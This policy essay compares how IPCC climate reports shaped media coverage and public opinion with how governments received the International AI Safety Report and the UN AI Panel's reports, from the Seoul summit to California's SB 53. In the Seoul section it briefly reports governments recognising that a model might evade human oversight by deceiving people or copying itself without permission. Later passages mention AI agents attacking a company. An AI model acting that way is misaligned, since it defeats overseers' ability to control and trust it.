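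The biggest rise that year came with the COP26 climate talks in Glasgow. Newspaper coverage in October, just before the talks, was at its second-highest level on record, according to Media and Climate Change Observatory's *The sobering realization that we’re going completely in the wrong direction* (2021). That attention also faded. Media and Climate Change Observatory's *The latest in a string of alarm bells about our changing climate* (2021) reports that newspaper coverage fell by 49% between November and December.

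The 2022 mitigation report came out during the war in Ukraine. The IPCC counted about 5,600 news articles featuring it, according to Climate Foresight's *Global media reactions to the IPCC's mitigation report*, but researchers who studied the coverage called the response muted. They found only 66 articles in three days on more than 20 popular British and American news sites, or about three per site. A report can therefore get thousands of articles worldwide but little coverage where most people get their news.

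### How journalists framed them

The headlines depended on which report the IPCC was releasing. Those about the 2021 physical science report quoted the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who called it "code red for humanity", a phrase that does not appear in the report. Coverage of the 2022 mitigation report was more hopeful. *Media response to 2022 IPCC report suggests shift to 'solutions-based reporting'* (Keating, 2025) describes a study of 66 articles by Wetts, Painter and Loy, which found that 70% mentioned available options for cutting emissions. British articles were more critical of removing carbon dioxide from the air, while American articles were more critical of phasing out fossil fuels.

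On social media, however, 60% of 56 popular posts about the same report contained none of the messages the IPCC had promoted, and many expressed hopelessness. An organisation can therefore persuade journalists to use its framing without persuading the people who share their articles.

The tone was hopeful partly because a report on mitigation is about solutions. But coverage of the 2014 mitigation report had focused on settled science and political struggle, so the subject doesn't fully explain the change. Merry and Mattingly's *Framing the climate crisis* used automated analysis of coverage of IPCC reports from 2013 to 2022 and found only limited changes in tone and content. Both results may be right, because Wetts and colleagues looked for particular messages in coverage of one report, while Merry and Mattingly looked for broad changes across many.

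Journalists' choices also varied by country. Preliminary research reported in Carbon Brief's *BBC most likely to portray IPCC science as contested* (2014) found that the British and Australian media discussed an apparent pause in surface warming in 2013 and 2014, but the media in China, Germany, Brazil and India did not. By 2021 the type of channel mattered more. Painter, Ettinger and colleagues watched coverage of the 2021 report on 30 news programmes from five countries for *Climate delay discourses present in global mainstream television coverage* (2023). They found that doubt about the science was largely absent from mainstream channels but still common on right-wing ones.

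In 2018, some news stories also overstated the 1.5°C report, implying that everyone would die without immediate action. Axios' *How the climate debate changed this week* (2018) called this inaccurate and "utterly immobilizing".

### What moved concern about climate change

Gallup found that 26% of Americans worried "a great deal" about climate change in 2004, 41% in 2007 and 28% in 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Shifting public opinion on climate change*. The IPCC published a full set of reports in 2007, but the rise can't be credited to them alone, because concern was already growing in 2006. Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* had come out in May of that year. Concern began to wane by late 2007, around the time the IPCC released its final synthesis report.

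Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, tried to separate these causes. Because pollsters ask different questions at irregular intervals, the researchers combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of concern from 2002 to 2010. They then tested how well weather, scientific information, media coverage, advocacy and "elite cues" (signals from political leaders) explained changes in the index, controlling for the economy and war deaths. They measured elite cues by counting congressional press statements, votes and hearings on climate change.

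Brulle and colleagues measured scientific information through articles in the journal *Science*, stories in 15 popular science magazines, and releases of major assessments, and they called its effect on public concern "minimal". The strongest influences were statements by Democrats in Congress, which raised concern, and Republican votes against environmental bills, which lowered it. More media coverage also raised concern, but much of that coverage was a response to politicians and the economy.

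Brulle later made a stronger claim in an interview quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013). He said there was no statistical relationship between providing information and public concern, because information had only increased while concern went up and down. That argument shows that information didn't cause the swings, but concern might have fallen further without it. *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle and Jenkins, 2012) gives a more careful summary, reporting no effect from routine research and "a slight effect" from major reports and popular science articles.

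The most direct test of whether reports affect concern came five years later. *The great divide* (Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster, 2017) used 145 polls from 2001 to 2014 to build separate indexes of concern about climate change for Democrats and Republicans. It then checked whether concern was different in quarters when the IPCC or the US government released a major climate assessment.

The table gives some of the estimates. A figure of 0.50 would mean that when a factor rises by one standard deviation, concern tends to rise by half a standard deviation. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

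| Factor | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a major climate report | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Stories in popular science magazines | 0.42* | −0.01 |
| Stories in the *New York Times* | 0.59* | 0.11 |
| Stories on ABC, CBS and NBC | 0.11 | 0.74* |
| Stories on PBS, the public broadcaster | 0.54* | −0.74* |
| Size of the economy (GDP) | 0.68* | −0.13 |
| Unemployment rate | −0.13 | −0.63* |

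Report releases had no detectable effect on either party. The increase in concern among Democrats that the 2017 article's abstract attributes to science came from the magazines. The abstract is easy to misread because it also lists major scientific reports among the possible causes.

The study still can't rule out a modest effect of reports. It covers only 54 quarters, which by a rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 0.25 either way. The true figure for Democrats could therefore be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3, a range that excludes an effect as large as the one for the *New York Times* but includes a useful one. A week of extra concern would also mostly disappear in a quarterly average. The method also treats every major assessment alike, whether it got 19% of climate coverage or 4%.

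The media estimates should also be read with caution. Among Republicans, the estimates for the commercial networks and PBS are equal and opposite, which often happens when two factors move together and a statistical model can't separate them. Newspapers may also write more about climate change because their readers are already worried. Carmichael and colleagues had too little data to test all the causes together, so the estimate for one factor may partly reflect another.

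A report could still work indirectly, by persuading politicians or editors who then influence everyone else. The 2012 model might miss this, because the effect would be counted as the politicians' influence. The 2017 test of reports left out politicians and news coverage, so any indirect effect within the same quarter would have counted towards the report, yet the test still found almost no effect. An indirect effect that took years would be much harder to detect.

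### Later research

The finding about politicians has held up fairly well. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change with evolution, another subject on which many conservatives disagree with the scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more doubtful about climate change but no more or less doubtful about evolution. Tesler also found that opinion on climate change responded to political messages over time, between countries and in an experiment. The experiment matters most because it addresses the possibility that politicians merely follow their voters.

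Research on individuals is more encouraging about the effect of reports. *Exposure to the IPCC special report on 1.5 °C global warming* (Ogunbode, Doran and Böhm, 2020) found, in a representative sample of Norwegians, that people who had come across the report were more concerned about climate change, except on the far right. *Exposure to and learning from the IPCC special report on 1.5 °C* (Doran, Ogunbode and colleagues, 2023) found, in another Norwegian survey, that people who had heard of the report were more likely to support climate protests and policies. But people who already care about climate change are more likely to notice a report about it, so neither survey shows that the report changed anyone's mind.

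Reports may affect individuals without changing national concern, as may be the case with extreme weather. Brulle and colleagues found that extreme weather didn't affect national concern in the United States. But *Climate hazard experience linked to increased climate risk perception worldwide*, based on 128,093 people in 142 countries, found that people who had been through a flood, heatwave or other hazard were more likely than others in the same country to call climate change a very serious threat. Yet concern wasn't necessarily higher in countries with more exposure to hazards, and the University of Amsterdam's *Extreme weather shapes climate change perceptions worldwide* (2025) suggests that political leadership, the media and culture explain the difference.

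### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Climate science is far more mature than the study of AI risk. In 2007 the IPCC could call some findings "very likely", meaning a probability above 90%, whereas the AI reports give no probability for any catastrophe. Even so, in one experiment described by Ekwurzel and colleagues, a quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean a probability below 70%. Readers of AI reports probably make similar mistakes, and may make worse ones, because a statement that something "may" happen gives them less to go on.

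Mistakes could also attract more attention than findings. In January 2010 American journalists reported on an error about Himalayan glaciers in the IPCC's 2007 impacts report. The controversy got less coverage than the original IPCC releases but more than the US assessments published shortly before and after it. The UN Panel runs a greater risk of this than the IPCC because it works faster and with less outside review.

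AI also changes faster, which makes the climate evidence a less reliable guide. By 2021 the IPCC had been giving much the same basic warning for three decades. An AI report can describe abilities that didn't exist a year earlier, so it is more likely to contain something new to readers. The small effect of climate reports may therefore understate the effect an AI report could have. But a new model or incident can also push the report out of the news within a week.

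The evidence on weather applies better to some AI risks than to others. Many people have encountered a deepfake or worried about losing work to AI, and personal experience may increase their concern as a flood does, but almost nobody has experienced losing control of an AI agent.

There is little evidence from the United States that line-by-line government approval of the IPCC's summaries helped with public opinion, even though politicians influence voters. US delegations joined in approving the summaries under presidents of both parties, and the partisan gap over climate change kept widening. The AI reports' lack of government approval is probably not a serious handicap in raising public concern, whatever its effect on their standing with officials.

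AI has no equivalent of the climate treaties. The Weekly Sift's *The Media is Failing Us on Climate Change* (2018) quotes the 1.5°C report's FAQ, which explains that countries invited the IPCC to write the report when they adopted the Paris Agreement. The agreement already contained the 1.5°C figure, so campaigners could use the report to hold governments to something they had signed. The report also gave the youth protests a target and a deadline, though it didn't start them, since Greta Thunberg had begun her school strike two months before it came out. An AI report can't do the same until governments agree on a target they can be measured against.

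News coverage of climate change increases around summits, as it did before Glasgow. The same is probably true of AI, so releasing AI reports just before AI summits may bring them more readers.

Partisan division is the biggest reason not to apply the American estimates directly to AI. According to Carmichael and colleagues, 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans worried a great deal or a fair amount about global warming in 1989. The gap had grown to 27 points by 2001 and 44 by 2016, when 84% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans were worried. All the time-series estimates come from after this gap opened, when many people already knew their party's position.

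Republicans and Democrats seem to agree about AI risk more than they did about climate change after 2001, which makes AI look more like climate change in 1989. The AI Policy Institute found that 84% of likely voters considered loss of control a serious risk, a share that would be almost impossible if only one party's supporters agreed. Supporters of both parties might therefore be more open to an AI report than they were to climate reports after 2001. But the climate figures show how quickly such agreement can disappear. If a party leader campaigned on an AI report's warning, that would probably raise concern among the leader's supporters more than the report's release would, and it could give the other party's supporters a reason to dismiss the report.

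## What governments did with the reports

Officials were always the main audience for the AI reports, so the public's limited attention doesn't settle whether the reports mattered. A government's response can reach one of four rungs on a ladder of influence:

1. **Received.** Officials acknowledge the report, for instance by welcoming it in a statement or giving it a slot at a meeting.
2. **Cited.** Officials rely on it in a law, a guidance document or a speech for a fact, a definition or a set of categories.
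3. **Adopted as a shared premise.** Several governments jointly accept its findings as a starting point for their policies.
4. **Changes a decision.** A government does something it would not have done without the report.

Official texts can show that governments received, cited or adopted a report, but they rarely show that it changed a decision, because that requires knowing what the government would have done without it. A report may also influence officials who never mention it in these texts.

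### From Seoul to New Delhi

Governments came closest to adopting the Safety Report as a shared basis for policy in Seoul in May 2024, before the first full edition existed. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU said they intended to use assessments such as the Safety Report "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". The words "where appropriate" let each of them decide when to do so.

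Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. In the text in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they "note the publication" of the interim report, diplomatic wording that commits nobody to anything. But they were specific about severe risks, recognising that a model might meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and that it might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds above which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

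This language probably didn't come from the interim report, which had been published only days earlier. The governments at Bletchley had already named biotechnology and systems that depart from human intent among their worries. The leaders also planned a network of government AI safety institutes, which began with ten members. In a joint mission statement quoted by the US Department of Commerce, the members describe building a common understanding of risks, based on their own work and wider science. The network was a real result of Seoul, but it can't be credited to the Safety Report, because the leaders announced the idea in the same document in which they promised to use the report.

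The Paris summit was held in February 2025, less than two weeks after the first full edition came out. In the passage of their statement that sums up the summit, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories used "safe" as one of several adjectives for the AI they want, along with "human-centric" and "ethical". They gave more space to narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that the summit should at least have addressed the security concerns in the Safety Report. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

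Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reported that neither country signed the summit declaration. Britain had commissioned the Safety Report, so its refusal was hardly a rejection of the science. A government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance". Signatures on a summit text are therefore a poor measure of what governments think of the report.

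A year later, the New Delhi declaration attracted far more support but contained much less about danger. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists the endorsers as 90 countries, including the United States and China, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. It mentions neither the Safety Report nor catastrophic risk. In the section on security, the participants wrote that a better understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important, and they recognised the value of "industry-led voluntary measures". They made no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) pointed out.

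The Safety Report team had announced through PR Newswire that its findings would inform discussions at the summit. They may well have done so in meetings, but nothing in the declaration visibly reflects them.

One explanation is that a group of 90 countries can agree on less than a group of 27. Many of the newcomers have little AI industry and more reason to ask for computing power and training than for limits on the most advanced models. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the G7, a small group of rich democracies, moved in the same direction. Lawfare describes the G7's approach to AI as moving from early enthusiasm to concern about safety and back to prosperity. At their June 2026 summit, G7 leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. Their other discussions of AI centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

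### The United States

The United States withdrew its backing from the Safety Report between the first and second full editions. Backing involves little more than nominating an adviser, so the withdrawal was mostly symbolic.

Bengio said American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put their country's name to the final version. The Department of Commerce, which had been involved the year before, gave no public explanation. The United States had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. It's unclear whether officials objected to something in the report or were withdrawing from another international project.

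Events at the UN nine days later fit the second explanation better. The General Assembly had created the UN Panel by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States allowed the Panel to be created without a vote, although it was clearly willing to object alone. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it.

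The United States had changed course by 12 February 2026, when it asked for a recorded vote on the Assembly's appointment of the Panel's 40 members. The vote was 117 in favour and two against, the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no position. Allies of the United States in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

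The US representative invoked sovereignty and called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that she said will decide economic and strategic competition. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) also quotes the representative, Lauren Lovelace, as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She said the United States would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and would work with "like-minded nations" instead.

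Lovelace was objecting to the UN's authority, not to any scientific finding, as the Panel hadn't published one yet. The Panel can't recommend policies, let alone dictate them. But its supporters hope that shared evidence will lead to shared rules, and Secretary-General António Guterres has said so openly. A government that opposes shared rules therefore has some reason to oppose an effort to produce shared evidence.

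Ukraine abstained for a different reason, and its abstention shouldn't be counted as support for the American position. It supported the Panel and joined a statement by the EU and others welcoming it, but had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, an expert in AI regulation whom Russia had nominated. Ukraine's representative said Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine couldn't reject him and approve the other 39.

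The American government also took steps to address dangerous AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the Brookings Institution and its partners, summarises what Washington did next. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a classified process for designating the most advanced models and a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing. In May, the government's AI testing centre had announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The government also held up Anthropic's Fable 5 until the end of June.

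Four months after declining to back the Safety Report, the United States stopped access to a commercial model, a more forceful step than anything the countries in New Delhi agreed to. The Brookings account does not connect this decision with either series of reports. Whether a government supports an international report is weak evidence of whether it will intervene when it is worried about a particular model.

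### From the UN's launch to the Security Council

Guterres presented the UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* as a reason to act. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he told governments "Do not wait" and said "we can no longer say we did not know". He concluded that people and governments will have less say the longer AI advances without shared rules, a political argument he made in his own name. He then left the scientists to explain their findings.

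Journalists immediately asked the co-chairs what governments should do. According to a United Nations transcript, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel hadn't recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations would make the Panel's work "very politicized". Maria Ressa said that avoiding them made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila, and that recommendations would come in Geneva the following week. Asked what would happen if governments did nothing, she said, speaking for herself, that journalists would have to take the facts to the public.

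The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) scheduled a one-hour plenary session on the Panel's report for the first morning. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) gives attendance as 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

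The meeting prescribed very little. Its main outcome was a summary, by the two diplomats who chaired it, of areas where views were converging. The recurring themes included human rights, child protection, cooperation and gaps between rich and poor countries. Guterres had set out four priorities, which IISD (2026) lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. The American delegation took part at working level, and its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth. The EU's speaker stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

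The consultations before the meeting help explain the result. They drew over 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many of the governments in Geneva, then, had come mainly to ask for help in using AI. A more alarming report might not have changed that, because a country with no data centres and few engineers can fully accept the warnings about loss of control and still consider being left behind its most urgent problem.

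At a private meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised two weeks later, several participants were moderately positive. They thought the Panel's report had helped the UN extend its discussion beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the Dialogue abstract and doubted that the General Assembly would agree on anything substantial in September unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models.

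Bengio addressed the Security Council on 23 September, two days after the Panel's brief on AI agents. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, published on his website, lists three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control. This time he made recommendations. He called for governments to license frontier AI as they do medicines, aircraft and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe both to train and to deploy. He also wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting them.

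The speech went well beyond the Panel's findings. Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent", though he added that the future was uncertain and debated. The Panel had declined to predict a severe loss of control. In July he had argued that recommendations would pollute the Panel's ability to provide evidence. He is entitled to his political opinions, and the Council presumably wanted to hear them, but many listeners won't have distinguished them from the Panel's views. Governments that already suspect the Panel of preparing the ground for regulation can now quote its co-chair calling for licences.

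Bengio said he was encouraged that Guterres and many national leaders had called that week for control of frontier AI. Those statements came after a summer in which AI agents attacked a real company, so the Panel's brief was at best one of several reasons for them. Since then, governments don't appear to have agreed at the UN to any of the measures he proposed.

### China's position

China has supported both series. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, nominated an adviser to the Safety Report and voted for the Panel's members, two of whom are Chinese. It did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement, the most specific of the summit texts on severe risk, but it endorsed the vaguer New Delhi declaration.

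China's stated priority is development. After the February vote, its representative asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. A commentary in Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) has a similar emphasis. It praises the *Preliminary Report* for putting the global South at the centre and points out that the report's account of open-weight AI includes Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. But it also lists loss of control among the dangers of AI agents and calls for early study of liability and international verification when agents cause harm. The commentary is not a statement of government policy.

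The state newspaper China Daily covered the 2026 Safety Report without playing down its subject, and quoted Stephen Clare, one of the report's lead writers, as saying that policymakers should try to understand a "potentially quite wild situation".

Participants in the private meeting said that the Safety Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law and guide the tracking of risks. This would put the Safety Report on the second rung of the ladder. A particular way of sorting risks is better evidence of borrowing than a general worry about safety, which any government could arrive at alone. However, the meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous, and the summary doesn't name the law. Someone would need to compare the law's wording and date with the report's to confirm the borrowing. Participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers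 would need to see evidence of human-level AI before taking catastrophic risk seriously, or whether recent models and American actions had already begun to change their minds.

China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July. Participants noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and some thought the organization was mostly for show. The United States leads a rival group, Pax Silica, which focuses on supply chains for chips and minerals. Both powers can therefore cooperate with other countries on AI without relying on the UN Panel's evidence.

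### Laws and guidance

The EU has the most detailed official rules that match the Safety Report's concerns. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers of the most powerful models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the chapter on safety and security, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, require signatories to assess every such model for four risks:

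- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs

For each risk, a company must estimate the probability and severity of harm, though the estimates can be qualitative, such as "moderate". It may then proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. The code goes further than the Safety Report, which gave no probability for any catastrophe. It also addresses the evidence dilemma, because signatories recognise the precautionary principle as important where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment.

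Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted the chapter, and Daniel Privitera, lead writer of the 2025 Safety Report, was a vice-chair of the same group. Some of what they learned from the report very likely affected their drafting.

But the list of risks has an older source. The drafters wrote that they took "international approaches" into account under recital 110 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage that already mentions these weapons, offensive hacking and problems of control. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before the interim Safety Report came out, so the report can't be the reason that EU law covers loss of control. It may have influenced the details or reassured the drafters that the list was still sound. The code also falls short of what ministers in Seoul had planned, because companies define their own risk thresholds and explain them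 to the EU's AI Office.

The strongest claim that the Safety Report influenced a binding law concerns California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, the law requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, comply with it and report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office. New York has a similar law. Participants in the meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that SB 53's public reporting provisions, which cover four categories of risk, draw on both the Safety Report and a report that California had commissioned.

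Several other explanations have to be tested before giving the Safety Report credit for the law itself.

Domestic politics explains the most about SB 53. A legislative analysis (California State Assembly, 2025) begins with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which aimed to prevent the catastrophic harms "that many experts have warned of". Legislators introduced it in February 2024, before any edition of the Safety Report existed. Newsom vetoed it that September, and in the veto message, which the analysis quotes, he asked for a solution based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He then convened a group of experts, whose report came out in June 2025, and SB 53 was written to carry out its recommendations. Each step follows from the one before, with no need for an international report to explain it. The first full Safety Report came out four months after the veto,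 so it can't be the origin of anything SB 53 shares with SB 1047.

Company lobbying may better explain why the law is modest than why it exists. Newsom had blocked the earlier bill as too sweeping, and the Assembly's analysts called SB 53 "very light-touch". But companies weren't united, and Anthropic had spoken in favour of the earlier bill.

Incidents don't explain much about why California passed SB 53. The attack on Hugging Face happened the summer after Newsom signed the law, but it might still influence how the state enforces or amends it.

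The strongest case for the Safety Report's influence on policy is through expert advice. Rishi Bommasani helped write the 2025 Safety Report and was then lead author on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Anka Reuel worked on both the California report and the EU code. Experts like these carry definitions and evidence from one document to the next, and may do so without a citation. Yet Newsom would have convened his group anyway, and its members could have read the underlying research themselves. Without the Safety Report, California would probably still have passed some transparency law in 2025, perhaps with slightly different definitions.

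The table places each case on the highest rung that the evidence supports.

| Case | Rung | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | Shared premise, but only as a promise | Intended to use such assessments to align policies |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Received | Noted the interim report |
| Paris summit, 2025 | Received at most | Timed for the summit; Tegmark said the summit hadn't addressed its security concerns |
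| New Delhi summit, 2026 | None visible in the declaration | No mention of the report or of catastrophic risk |
| Geneva Dialogue, 2026 | Received | One-hour presentation and a summary by the chairs |
| EU code, 2025 | Unclear | Similar risks and shared drafters, but the list comes from an earlier law |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Cited, according to anonymous participants | Said to draw on the Safety Report for incident reporting |
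| Chinese AI law | Cited, according to anonymous participants | Said to use the report's risk categories |
| US executive order, 2026 | None known | No documented connection |

None of these cases clearly reaches the top rung. This is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because officials rarely record that a report changed their minds, and the UN Panel's first report is only five months old.

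### Groundwork or a substitute for action?

Supporters of the reports argue that governments have to agree on the facts before they can agree on rules. Two countries can't negotiate a treaty on AI incidents if one counts every failed test and the other counts only attacks with victims. Ressa said that scientists from every region had reached the same conclusions from the same evidence, and that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the Panel's work. Participants in the Brookings meeting thought that international forums were converging on a similar set of risks, partly because of the two reports. New York and California have already coordinated their definitions of an AI incident. On this view, the reports are a slow but necessary step, and a lack of treaties after three years is no surprise.

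Critics can answer that a report lets governments look busy with little effort. A minister who faces questions about AI catastrophe can point to a hundred experts studying it and sign a declaration that commits nobody. Meanwhile, the voluntary measures that governments praised in New Delhi have become weaker. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), published during the Geneva Dialogue, describes a Future of Life Institute assessment that found the largest developers had weakened important commitments. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, and three companies failed. The institute campaigns for stricter rules and chose the grading scheme, but its conclusion matches the worry that voluntary safeguards are weakening before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

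The summit declarations became vaguer over time, even though the 2026 Safety Report contained much more evidence than the interim one. This counts against the supporters' view that shared premises lead steadily to agreements. Supporters can reply that the detailed work moved elsewhere, since the EU code is far more precise than anything from Seoul. That is true, but the code mostly binds companies to a law that the EU had already passed.

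Critics also lack clear evidence that reports substitute for action. They would need to find a government that was ready to act and commissioned a report instead. The best example is California, where Governor Newsom vetoed a strict bill and asked experts for advice. Critics would say the experts' report gave him an excuse for a year's delay and a weaker law, while supporters would say it provided the common ground that finally allowed a law to pass. Both accounts fit the facts, and the report was California's own rather than an international one.

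Ten years of groundwork might be sensible if severe risks are decades away, but disastrous if they are two years away. The reports contain no estimate that would settle how much time there is. Bengio asked the Security Council for licensing, so he evidently thinks governments are moving too slowly.

The next opportunity is the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, the last that the General Assembly has authorised so far. A common definition of an AI incident would be a modest goal. Bengio has asked for one, the OECD has published a classification that governments could start from, and agreeing on a definition wouldn't require anyone to accept a probability of catastrophe. If governments can't agree even on that, after two UN reports and an attack reported around the world, it will be harder to argue that a lack of shared evidence was the obstacle.
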